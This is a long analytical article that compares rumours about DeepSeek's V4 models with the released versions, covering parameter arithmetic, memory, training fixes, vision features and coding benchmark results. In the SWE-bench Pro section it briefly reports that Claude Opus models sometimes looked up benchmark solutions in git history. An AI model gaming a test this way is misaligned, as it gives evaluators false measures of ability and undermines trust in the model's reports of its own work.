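DeepSeek published a configuration file with each model, so anyone can check the parameter totals. Hugging Face hosts the file for V4-Pro. V4-Pro represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. An expert multiplies that list by two different matrices (grids of parameters) to produce two lists of 3,072 numbers each. One of these lists acts as a gate that strengthens or weakens the entries of the other. A third matrix turns the result back into a list of 7,168 numbers.

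In symbols, with $x$ for the token's list and $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ for the matrices, an expert computes

$$y = W_3\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1x)\odot W_2x\right)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Engineers call this arrangement SwiGLU, and it matters again when training goes wrong.

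Each matrix has 7,168 × 3,072 entries, so one expert has

$$3 \times 7168 \times 3072 \approx 66 \text{ million parameters.}$$

V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 routed experts that the model selects from. Together, these routed experts have about 1.55 trillion parameters. The shared experts, one in each layer, add another 4 billion in total.

The active parameters can be counted the same way. Each token passes through six routed experts and one shared expert in each layer, and 7 × 61 × 66 million is about 28 billion. DeepSeek gives the active total as 49 billion, so about 21 billion must be outside the experts. Just under 2 billion of those are in the tables that convert tokens to lists of numbers and back. Nearly all the rest are in attention, the part of the model that uses earlier tokens to process the current one. Adding the 21 billion to the parameters in all the experts gives 1.57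 trillion, which DeepSeek rounds to 1.6 trillion.

V4-Flash has fewer layers, and its experts are smaller and fewer. According to its configuration file, each expert has 3 × 4,096 × 2,048 parameters, or about 25 million. With 256 routed experts in each of 43 layers, that comes to 277 billion. Each token uses seven experts in each layer, which account for 7.6 billion of the 13 billion active parameters. The other 5.4 billion or so are outside the experts. The whole model adds up to roughly 284 billion parameters, as DeepSeek states.

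### Memory

Nearly 99 per cent of V4-Pro's parameters are in its experts, so the memory it needs depends mostly on how they are stored. DeepSeek uses four bits for each parameter of a routed expert and eight bits for most of the others. At four bits each, 1.55 trillion parameters take up about 0.78 terabytes. Every group of 32 also shares a scaling factor, which brings the experts to a little over 0.8 terabytes. Willison found that the whole V4-Pro download was 865 gigabytes, which fits this calculation, and that V4-Flash was 160 gigabytes. DeepSeek also released the base version of V4-Pro with its experts at eight bits, which needs about twice the space.

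Four bits can represent only sixteen codes, so each parameter is a coarse approximation. Rounding a model's parameters only after training usually makes it worse. During post-training, DeepSeek therefore kept a precise 32-bit copy of each expert parameter, rounded it to four bits before every calculation, and applied the training corrections to the precise copy. The model thus learned to work with the rounded values it would have in use.

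The total parameter count also limits who can run the model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, describes a setup that divides V4-Pro among eight processors. Each must hold about 108 gigabytes of the model, plus the memory for users' conversations.

Introl, by contrast, had written in its one-trillion-parameter post that V4 would run on two RTX 4090s, gaming graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory between them. It also claimed that four of the cards and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory would hold the "full weights". That makes 352 gigabytes, but a trillion parameters at four bits each need 500, so by Introl's own figures the weights would not fit. The company may have been thinking of the 32 billion active parameters, which would fit on one card. But each new token can need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them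 available.

### Cost per token and knowledge

As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 98 billion operations per token for V4-Pro, 74 billion for V3.2 and 26 billion for V4-Flash. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3.2 but needs only about a third more computation on a short text. On long texts, attention accounts for most of the computation, and V4's newer design reduces it enough that even V4-Pro needs less than V3.2.

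Storing the experts in four bits does not speed up the arithmetic on today's chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report, current hardware multiplies four-bit by eight-bit numbers no faster than it multiplies two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could be a third more efficient at this. For now, the format saves memory and the time spent moving parameters, which is still a large part of the cost of running a model.

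More parameters also let a model store more facts. DeepSeek tested the base versions of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro under the same conditions, so post-training did not affect the results.

| Test | What it contains | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric | Facts the model must recall unaided | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
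| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions from many fields | 45.0 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| CMath | School mathematics in Chinese | 92.6 | 93.6 | 90.9 |

V4-Pro recalls facts far better than V4-Flash, but its lead disappears in the last two tests, where both models already score high. The gap in factual knowledge remained after post-training, with the two models almost 24 points apart on SimpleQA-Verified at maximum reasoning.

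Factors other than size also matter. V4-Flash beat V3.2 on all three knowledge tests with less than half as many parameters, which DeepSeek credits to its architecture, better data and improvements in training. The link between size and scores is even weaker across companies. Kimi K2.6, which is almost four times as large as V4-Flash and close to the size rumoured for V4, scored 36.9 on SimpleQA-Verified in DeepSeek's own tests, less than three points above V4-Flash. Someone who knew the true parameter count in advance could have predicted V4-Pro's memory needs to within a few per cent, but not its scores on knowledge tests.

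### Keeping the training stable

Models of this size are hard to train, partly because numbers can grow out of control as they pass through the layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to a running total and passes it on. V4 keeps four of these totals side by side and mixes them at every layer, which gives it more capacity with little extra computation. But if the mixing enlarged the numbers by 10 per cent each time, they would be more than 300 times too large after 61 layers.

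DeepSeek prevents this with Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections. Each layer mixes the totals using a four-by-four matrix. Every entry must be zero or more, and every row and column must add up to one, so the mixing can average the totals but cannot amplify them. This remains true when many such matrices are applied one after another. DeepSeek produces each matrix by making all the entries positive and then rescaling the columns and the rows in turn, twenty times. Introl, summarising DeepSeek's earlier paper on the method, reported that it held amplification to 1.6 times, compared with 3,000 times without the constraint. Some amplification presumably remains because twenty rounds of rescaling only approximately satisfy the constraint.

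Introl correctly predicted that V4 would use this method. DeepSeek had published the paper around New Year, so Introl didn't need leaked information to make the prediction.

The training run still had loss spikes. The loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text, and it normally falls during training. In a spike it rises suddenly, and the model can lose some of what it has learned. The usual fix is to resume training from a copy saved before the spike. DeepSeek tried that, but the spikes kept coming back.

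The company found that they always occurred with abnormally large values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make those values worse. It calls this a "vicious cycle" but doesn't explain the steps. One plausible explanation is that a large change to the parameters alters which tokens each expert receives, and processing unfamiliar tokens then causes more large changes.

DeepSeek's first remedy, Anticipatory Routing, breaks the cycle by keeping a sudden change in the parameters from immediately changing the routing. At training step $t$, the model processes the text with its current parameters, $\theta_t$, but chooses experts with slightly older ones, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$. Loading two versions of such a huge model would add a lot of overhead, so DeepSeek fetches the text for step $t$ early, while the older parameters are still in place, works out which experts each token will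 need, and saves the list until that step.

Anticipatory Routing adds about 20 per cent to training time while it is switched on, so DeepSeek left it off until an automatic check detected a spike. The system then went back to a slightly earlier point in training, used Anticipatory Routing for a while and returned to normal training. According to DeepSeek, the overhead across the whole training run was negligible.

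The other remedy, SwiGLU clamping, limits the large values directly. Each expert multiplies two lists together, as in the formula above, so two large entries can produce a very large one. DeepSeek kept the entries of $W_2x$ between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no product could exceed 100. The gate needs no lower limit because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. DeepSeek used clamping throughout the training of both models.

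DeepSeek reports that neither remedy made the models worse, but it gives no figures to support this and does not say how many spikes there were. It says it does not fully understand why the remedies work, and that it published them so other researchers could investigate.

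## Reported to generate text, images and video

The claim that V4 would generate images and video came from two people who spoke to the Financial Times in late February. In PYMNTS's summary, they described V4 as a "multimodal" model with "picture, video and text-generating functions". The released V4 produces only text, and by late November 2026 DeepSeek had released no model in the V4 family that generates images or video.

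PYMNTS's phrase is slightly ambiguous. Most people would take "generating" to cover all three, but the hyphen joins it only to "text", so the phrase could also describe a model that works with pictures and video but generates only text. TechNode, which credited the Financial Times directly, wrote unambiguously that V4 was "capable of generating text, images, and video". If TechNode worked from the original article, the Financial Times probably meant generation. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China's AI ambitions against US rivals* has nearly the same wording as TechNode, but it is probably a rewrite of the PYMNTS article, since both move on from V4 to the same unrelated remarks by the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

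Other sites changed the claim when they repeated it. COINTURK FINANCE wrote that V4 could "handle" images, video and text, which could mean accepting them as input, generating them or both. i-SCOOP wrote that V4 would generate pictures, video and text "in a single unified model" and called this a major shift from V3. Nothing in the three summaries of the Financial Times story supports the word "unified". The word matters because a company can offer image generation without building it into its language model.

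### Reading pictures and drawing them

A language model that reads pictures has an added encoder, which cuts each picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. A second, much smaller network converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes them together with the user's words and answers in text. Because the output is still text, a company can add this ability to a model it has already trained.

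Generating images requires additional components on the output side. Many image generators use diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. Video generators often work the same way, but they must also keep people and objects consistent across frames, and a 15-second video at 24 frames a second has 360 of them.

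Another method is to train a language model to generate a picture as a sequence of visual codes, much as it generates text. Each code comes from a fixed list of several thousand and stands for a small patch of a picture. A decoder then turns the codes into pixels. DeepSeek used this method in Janus-Pro, a small model with open weights that could both describe pictures and draw them. It released Janus-Pro in January 2025, a week after R1.

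A chatbot can also pass a request for a picture to a separate image generator. The picture appears in the chat, but the language model has written only a description of it. Reports that V4 would generate images could therefore have been true of DeepSeek's plans for its app even if the V4 model itself produced only text.

### Text only in April

The day after the preview came out, Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Is Here* (2026) reported that both V4 models could "only process text for now". DeepSeek wrote in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, "We are also working on incorporating multimodal capabilities to our models", but did not specify whether it meant taking in images or producing them. Gizchina assumed V4 would be able to process images and video, whereas TechNode's story eight weeks earlier had used "multimodal" to mean producing them.

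The technical report also lists mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories" as V4's pre-training data. The last item is vague enough to include pictures, but they would have been of little use because V4 has no component for reading or drawing them.

V4's vocabulary, which DeepSeek kept almost unchanged from V3, is stronger evidence against image generation. A model that generates images as visual tokens needs thousands of extra tokens in its vocabulary or a separate output layer for them, and DeepSeek describes neither.

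V4 can still produce visual material by writing the code for it. DeepSeek illustrated its launch notice with a sample PDF that V4-Pro generated, and the technical report's examples include a joint marketing proposal for a bubble tea brand and the Beijing Subway. DeepSeek had people compare V4-Pro's work with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese. V4-Pro won or drew 63 per cent of the comparisons, but DeepSeek conceded that the visual design of its slides had "substantial room for improvement". This may be partly because V4-Pro could not see the finished slides.

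### From the app to the API

Before the launch, DeepSeek appeared to be working on image reading. On 7 April a programmer on Weibo, a Chinese social network, posted a screenshot of a test version of DeepSeek's chat interface. TechNode (2026) reported that the screenshot suggested a vision mode, but DeepSeek did not include one when it updated its website the next day.

ArcThink's *DeepSeek V4 Vision Mode* reported that the vision mode reached DeepSeek's app five days after the preview. Blockport's *DeepSeek adds image and video mode; V4 runs on four chips* reported that a small group of users was testing the mode and that it could process videos as well as photos. Blockport cited Chen Xiaokang, who leads DeepSeek's multimodal team. Neither site is a strong source, but they agree that the mode existed, and DeepSeek's later releases fit their accounts. ArcThink called the design "mounted",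 which suggests DeepSeek had attached an image reader to a finished language model.

DeepSeek did not put V4-Flash-Vision-Exp ("Exp" is short for experimental) on its API until 21 August. Bloomberg's story, which the Deccan Chronicle published as *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026), described it as a version of the "text-only" V4-Flash with multimodal capabilities added. Caixin's *DeepSeek Enters the Multimodal AI Race with Experimental Vision Model* (2026) called it, more exactly, a "visual-understanding model". DeepSeek published the weights on 31 August.

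To make the model, DeepSeek added visual modules to V4-Flash and trained it further on understanding images. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* describes a 32-layer image encoder, followed by a two-layer network that converts its output for the language model. Together they add about half a billion parameters, less than 0.2 per cent of V4-Flash's total. The weights come to 148 gibibytes (about 159 gigabytes), almost the same as the download of V4-Flash without vision, so running the model with vision would take hardly any more memory.

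According to DeepSeek's release note, the model accepts text and images mixed together, and each image counts as at most 384 tokens. DeepSeek charged for these tokens at V4-Flash's usual rate. A million tokens would cover about 2,600 images and would have cost 14 cents at the price Gizchina gave in April. The low limit probably loses some detail, because a full page of small print has to fit into the same 384 tokens as a simple photograph. DeepSeek does not mention video in the note, although a developer could send individual frames as images.

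DeepSeek said that V4-Flash-Vision-Exp matched V4-Flash on text, including agent work, reasoning and world knowledge. If so, the extra training did not damage the model's existing skills. DeepSeek also reported "a major leap over V4-Flash" on multimodal agent benchmarks, which test whether a model can complete multi-step tasks involving images. That comparison is weak because V4-Flash could not process the images itself and could at best have used other software to extract some of their content.

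DeepSeek's comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, is more informative. Its release note describes V4-Flash-Vision-Exp's multimodal agent performance as "close to Opus-4.8", which presumably means slightly below it. Bloomberg's headline left out that the claim applies only to multimodal agent tests. According to vLLM, DeepSeek ran its evaluations at maximum reasoning effort, so the claim also applies to the model's slowest setting.

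### Vision from the start of training

On 10 September, less than three weeks after releasing V4-Flash-Vision-Exp on the API, DeepSeek retired it along with V4-Flash. It redirected requests for both to a new model, V4.1-Flash, which it described as having "native visual understanding". "Native" means that DeepSeek trained the model on images and text together from the start. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a multimodal pre-training corpus of 45 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, without images.

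DeepSeek trained an image encoder from scratch and named it DeepSeek-ViT, after the Vision Transformer, a standard design that treats the squares of a picture much as a language model treats tokens. DeepSeek-ViT encodes each square's row and column in a way that works at any resolution. The standard version gives each square a fixed position number, which is awkward when pictures vary in shape and size. DeepSeek also replaced the usual first step with a plain matrix multiplication so that it could train the encoder with Muon, the method it had already used to adjust V4's parameters.

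Pictures can use up a lot of the context window. If an encoder cut an image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide, a common choice, it would produce 96 × 96, or 9,216, lists of numbers. DeepSeek reduces the count by joining the lists from each block of three by three squares end to end. A small network called a projector then turns the long list into a single one that the language model can use:

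$$e=\mathrm{MLP}\left([v_1;\,v_2;\,\dots;\,v_9]\right)$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_9$ are the lists for nine neighbouring squares, the semicolons mean the lists are joined end to end, MLP is the projector, and $e$ is what the language model receives in place of a token. This reduces the 9,216 lists in the example to 1,024. Joining the lists loses no information, but the projector may have to discard some detail. DeepSeek says this reduction effectively lets the model take images of up to about 1,344 by 1,344 pixels.

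Mixing images with text makes it harder to balance the load in a mixture-of-experts model. Training is inefficient when some experts receive far more tokens than others, so DeepSeek gives each expert in V4 a single correction, which the system lowers when the expert receives too many tokens and raises when it receives too few. Suppose half the training tokens come from images, and one of two experts takes all of those while the other takes all the text. Each handles half the total, so the load looks balanced, but one expert has to process every token in a batch that contains only text.

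V4.1-Flash therefore has separate corrections for text and images. For a token of type $m$, either text or image, the model picks the experts with the highest values of

$$s_i+b_i^{(m)}$$

where $s_i$ is the routing score of expert $i$ and $b_i^{(m)}$ is that expert's correction for tokens of type $m$. After each training step, the system updates the text corrections from the text load and the image corrections from the image load. The corrections affect only which experts the model picks. When it combines the experts' results, it weights them by the original scores, so an expert that gets a token merely because it was idle doesn't gain extra influence over the answer.

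In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash beat the much larger Kimi K3 at visual reasoning and at interpreting professional charts. It can also take a screenshot of a web page or document it has made and correct any faults it finds, which V4-Pro could not do with its slides. But DeepSeek acknowledges "a distinct overall performance gap" between V4.1-Flash and the largest closed models on multimodal work. Three weeks earlier, DeepSeek had claimed to be close to Opus 4.8, but only on agent tasks, so the later statement is the better guide to its models' visual ability.

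For all these changes at the input, V4.1-Flash still answers only in text.

### Speech, but no pictures or video

DeepSeek next added audio on 13 November, when it released what it calls its Full-Suite App API. A banner on its developer site lists the services now available as web search, file input, URL reading, model safety and "ASR, TTS and more". Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text, and text-to-speech (TTS) turns text into speech.

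With these speech services, a developer can build a voice assistant around a language model that doesn't process or produce audio. Speech recognition transcribes the user's question, the model answers in text, and speech synthesis turns the answer into audio. DeepSeek does not name the models behind the speech services in the banner. It offers them alongside web search as components for building a chatbot, so they are probably separate from V4.1-Flash. None of the three summaries of the Financial Times story mentions speech, but DeepSeek offered it to developers before images or video.

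DeepSeek's list of releases up to 13 November includes no image or video generator. The list omits Janus-Pro and the official V4-Flash of 31 July, so DeepSeek could have published another small research model without listing it, but a V4 model that generated video would have been much harder to overlook.

On 31 July, the day DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash, two other Chinese companies released models that generate video. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, and MiniMax released H3. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reported that H3 takes in text, images, video and audio and generates up to 15 seconds of video with stereo sound. H3 is much closer to what the Financial Times' sources had described than anything DeepSeek has released.

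### What the sources may have meant

DeepSeek may have planned these features for V4 and then postponed them. The evidence for reading images fits this explanation well. A vision mode seems to have been in a test interface two weeks before the preview, and some users had it within days of the launch. There is no similar evidence for generating images. If Reuters was right that Chinese chipmakers had V4 by late February, DeepSeek had probably done most of the pre-training by the time the Financial Times published its story. V4 would already have had its text vocabulary and no way to generate images. DeepSeek might have dropped a plan to connect a separate image generator, but it is unlikely to have removed image generation from V4 itself at the last minute.

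The sources could also have been talking about another project. DeepSeek had a multimodal team and had already built a model that generates images, Janus-Pro. But no such project has come to light, and the founder's reported views make one for video less likely. According to a transcript of a four-hour investor meeting, described by TechNode (2026) citing the Chinese outlet IT Home, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek was not prioritising video generation, 3D generation or world models, which predict how an environment will change. He reportedly considered them useful applications but not central to developing intelligence, and said DeepSeek would still develop multimodal capabilities for its products. His reported list of non-priorities did not include still images.

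The transcript may not be genuine. Bloomberg said in a story published by Fortune (2026) on 25 July that it had not verified the posts about the transcript. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had suspended a fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of comments to investors. This suggests that Liang did make some comments, but not that the transcript is accurate. The comments also date from a financing deal that closed in June, so DeepSeek's priorities could have changed since February.

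The simplest explanation, and probably the best, is that someone misunderstood "multimodal". DeepSeek was working on a model that could take images as input, which engineers would call multimodal. Someone who passed on or reported this could have assumed the word meant that the model would generate them. AFP made that assumption in print in April. There is no direct evidence that the Financial Times or its sources made the same mistake, and two people who knew DeepSeek's plans well should have known the difference. But this explanation does not require a hidden project or a late change to the model, and it fits the image-reading models that DeepSeek later released.

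## Reported to be strong at coding

The earliest claim about V4 was that it was strong at coding. The Information wrote in January that V4 "outperformed existing models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series" in employees' early tests on DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. Reuters softened "outperformed" to "could outperform".

Neither article gives a score, names a test or identifies which Claude and GPT models V4 had beaten. In early January the strongest candidates were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. By the end of April, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. V4 could therefore have beaten every rival in January and trailed several at launch, in which case the reports would still have been accurate.

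### The leaked scores

A screenshot on X listed V4 at 83.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, ahead of Opus 4.5 at 80.9 and GPT-5.2 at 80.0. *DeepSeek V4: Rumors vs Reality for the Next Big Coding Model*, by the coding-tool company Kilo, traced the figure to a deleted Reddit post and a tweet.

BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* called the figure fabricated and gave two reasons. The better one was that the screenshot also included a score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that nobody had evaluated V4 on it.

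The other reason was a score of 99.4 per cent on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Critics called this impossible because the highest score below 100 per cent is 119 out of 120, or 99.2 per cent. That presumably assumes four attempts at each of the contest's 30 problems. With six attempts at each, 179 correct answers out of 180 would come to 99.4 per cent, so the score is possible but may still not be genuine.

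In April, DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro scored 80.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, three points below the figure in the supposed leak and just below Opus 4.5's score.

### DeepSeek's April scores

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, the company compared V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting with five other models. The table leaves out one of them, GLM-5.1. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, and a dash means DeepSeek gave no score.

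| Test | What the model must do | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Solve contest problems | 93.5 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| Codeforces | Solve harder contest problems | 3206 | – | 3168 | 3052 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real projects | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make longer, harder changes to real projects | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
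| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fix faults in several programming languages | 76.2 | 77.5 | – | – | 76.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

V4-Pro led in the two contest tests and in none of the others.

A programming contest problem is a short, self-contained task. It specifies exactly what a program must do, and the program passes if it gives the right output for a set of hidden inputs. LiveCodeBench collects these problems from contest websites and keeps adding new ones, so testers can choose problems a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

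Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates contestants much as chess players are rated. DeepSeek could not enter V4-Pro directly, so it simulated contests using 114 problems from 14 contests held between May and November 2025 in Division 1, the division for stronger competitors. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem. DeepSeek then picked ten at random and treated them, in random order, as a contestant's successive submissions. If the third was the first to pass, for example, the model received the median score of the humans who had solved that problem after two failed attempts.

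DeepSeek added up these scores to get the model's total for each contest, then used that total to determine its rank among the contestants and estimate its rating. It averaged the ratings over all possible draws and all 14 contests. V4-Pro ranks 23rd among human competitors by this method.

The lead over GPT-5.4 is small. Under the usual rating formula, the probability that a player rated $R_A$ beats one rated $R_B$ is

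$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

V4-Pro, rated 3206, would finish ahead of the closed model, rated 3168, about 55 per cent of the time. DeepSeek described the two as "comparable" and claimed that an open model had matched a closed one on this task for the first time.

The simulation also gives a slow model a higher score than it would earn in a live contest. Points on Codeforces fall over time, and DeepSeek scored V4-Pro as if it had worked at a typical human's speed, however long it had taken. The contests were at least five months old by April, so V4's training data may have included some of the problems or discussions of them.

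### Repairing real software

Most paid programming looks more like the SWE-bench tests. The tester gives the model the original bug report and a copy of a real project from before someone fixed the bug. The model has to find the relevant code among many files and change it. The tester then runs checks the model hasn't seen, to confirm that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken.

DeepSeek ran these tests, and Terminal-Bench, in its own framework. V4 had two tools, one to run commands and one to edit files. It could take up to 500 steps, with a context window of 512,000 tokens.

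SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the 0.2-point gap between V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 is one task. All four models in that row are effectively tied. The test had also lost much of its credibility by then. OpenAI, which published the Verified version in August 2024, said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the test was "increasingly contaminated". The projects and their fixes are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data.

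V4-Pro did worse on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead. It beat only Gemini, and trailed Kimi K2.6 by about three points, GLM-5.1 by exactly three, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by about two.

SWE-bench Pro has problems too. In May the startup Datacurve found that the test's checks had accepted wrong answers 8.5 per cent of the time, and that Claude Opus models had sometimes looked up the solutions in git, which stores a project's history. These findings come from Machine Herald's *DeepSWE Benchmark Puts GPT-5.5 First* (2026), an article that an AI model wrote from other sources. If they are right, gaps of two or three points on this test mean little.

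The difference was clearer on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.4 scored seven points higher than V4-Pro. Gemini, Kimi and Opus scored close to V4-Pro. GLM's developers had pointed out that some of the tasks had faulty set-ups, but DeepSeek reported results on the original test for consistency. It added that V4-Pro scored about 72 on a corrected subset.

V4-Pro's results on contests and repairs may differ partly because writing out its reasoning helps it much more with contest problems. Its score on LiveCodeBench rises from 56.8 without reasoning to 93.5 with the most reasoning, while its score on SWE-bench Verified rises only from 73.6 to 80.6. An agent repairing software also gets information from running the code, and it can fail because it looked in the wrong file, which skill with algorithms won't fix.

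DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro was comparable to Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on coding-agent tasks, but that all three "still lag behind their closed-source counterparts". In its launch-day post, Hugging Face called V4's benchmark numbers in general "competitive, but not SOTA" (state of the art).

Oddly, the base version of V4-Pro, before post-training, scored lower than the base version of V3.2 on BigCodeBench, a test of writing short programs that use existing software libraries. The scores in DeepSeek's technical report are 59.2 and 63.9, and DeepSeek doesn't explain the gap. On HumanEval, an older and simpler test, V4-Pro led by 76.8 to 62.8. Much of V4-Pro's coding ability therefore probably came from post-training.

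### The test on DeepSeek's own work

The January claim rested on internal tests, one of which DeepSeek published in April. For this test, DeepSeek collected about 200 difficult tasks from more than 50 of its engineers. The tasks included adding features, fixing bugs, reorganising code and diagnosing faults, in languages and tools such as Rust, C++, PyTorch and CUDA. Each came with the original code, an environment to run it in and a human-written marking scheme. DeepSeek kept 30 of the tasks after what it calls "rigorous quality filtering".

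| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% |
| V4-Pro, highest reasoning setting | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking | 73% |

The best result in the test was 80 per cent.

These percentages are coarse because the test had only 30 tasks. V4-Pro passed 20, and Opus 4.5 passed 21, or 22 with thinking. The 95 per cent confidence interval around V4-Pro's result runs from about 49 to 81 per cent, so the test can't show which of the two is better. V4-Pro's six-task lead over Sonnet 4.5 is stronger evidence of a difference, but not conclusive.

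The selection of tasks is a bigger concern than the sample size. DeepSeek dropped about 170 of the 200 tasks and doesn't say what counted as poor quality. If its staff had already seen how V4 did on some of them, even filtering in good faith could have favoured V4. The tasks also came from DeepSeek's own code, which may resemble what the company used in training. But they are private tasks from real work, so the other models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. V4 also didn't come first, as it presumably would have if DeepSeek had rigged the test.

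This result doesn't fit the January claim very well. Opus 4.5 was already on sale when The Information's sources spoke, and three and a half months later V4-Pro had not overtaken it on either DeepSeek's own test or SWE-bench Verified. The employees may have been comparing V4 with Sonnet 4.5, or they may have been using contest problems, since the Codeforces simulation is also an internal benchmark and V4-Pro leads in it. In either case, the sources would have been telling the truth, but the newspapers would have stated the claim too broadly.

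DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro for coding in their daily work. It asked whether the model was ready to be their default coding model, compared with other leading models. Fifty-two per cent said yes, 39 per cent leaned towards yes and fewer than 9 per cent said no. Respondents complained that the model made trivial mistakes, misread vague requests and sometimes overthought.

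DeepSeek was asking its own staff about its own product, so some may have said yes out of politeness or pride. Depending on how DeepSeek chose the 85 respondents, the survey may also have missed people who had tried V4-Pro and gone back to something else. Nearly half of this friendly group still did not give a plain yes, which is more telling than the yeses.

DeepSeek's summary of internal feedback on WeChat was more modest than the January reports. According to OODA Loop, the company said V4-Pro gave a better experience than Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.6's non-thinking mode, but lagged behind its thinking mode.

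### Outside tests of the preview

Independent testers soon evaluated V4 and mostly found it weaker than DeepSeek had. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) a week after the launch. In late May, Datacurve released DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, and Machine Herald reported its results. The academic paper *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tested models on projects whose requirements develop over several rounds.

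| Test | V4-Pro preview | Claude | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, run by CAISI | 74 | 79 (Opus 4.6) | 81 |
| PortBench, run by CAISI | 44 | 60 (Opus 4.6) | 78 |
| EvoCode-Bench | 30.6 | 54.0 (Opus 4.7) | 52.4 |
| DeepSWE, run by Datacurve | 8 | 54 (Opus 4.7) | 70 |

CAISI measured a lower score for V4-Pro on SWE-bench Verified than DeepSeek reported, partly because it used a smaller token budget and a different agent program. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. But Opus 4.6 scored only about two points lower under CAISI's conditions, while V4-Pro scored between six and seven points lower. As a result, V4-Pro tied with Opus 4.6 in DeepSeek's table but trailed it by five points in CAISI's.

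PortBench is the more useful of the two. CAISI built it and has kept it private, so no model can have trained on the answers. The task is to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. On PortBench, V4-Pro was 16 points behind Opus 4.6 and only three ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, a much smaller model from the same family as the one V4-Pro had matched on Codeforces.

CAISI also combined all its tests, which cover science, mathematics, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity as well as programming, into one estimate of ability. Its statistical model comes from research on school exams. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability of success is

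$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, and scaled them so that an extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. CAISI concluded that V4-Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

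CAISI, as a US agency, has an interest in finding a Chinese model behind, and nobody outside it can check PortBench. But it chose its tests before it saw any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test to check that it was running V4-Pro properly. The eight-month gap is an average over five fields, so it is only a rough guide to coding. DeepSeek itself estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning.

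V4-Pro scored only 30.6 on EvoCode-Bench because the main score allows four attempts and stops a model at the first round it fails. When the testers gave it a correct solution to the earlier rounds and asked for just the next step, it passed 56.4 per cent of the time, against 76.7 for Opus 4.7. A modest difference in single steps grows quickly when each step depends on the last. V4-Pro scored zero on the tasks whose specification changed along the way, but the paper's completion rates are consistent with only 26 tasks in total, so that zero may reflect two or three failures. V4-Flash scored 9.4 overall.

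The most lopsided result was on DeepSWE, where the preview solved eight per cent of 113 tasks, or about nine. DeepSeek later reported a score of 12.8 for the preview on the same test, so Datacurve's set-up was not the reason for the poor result.

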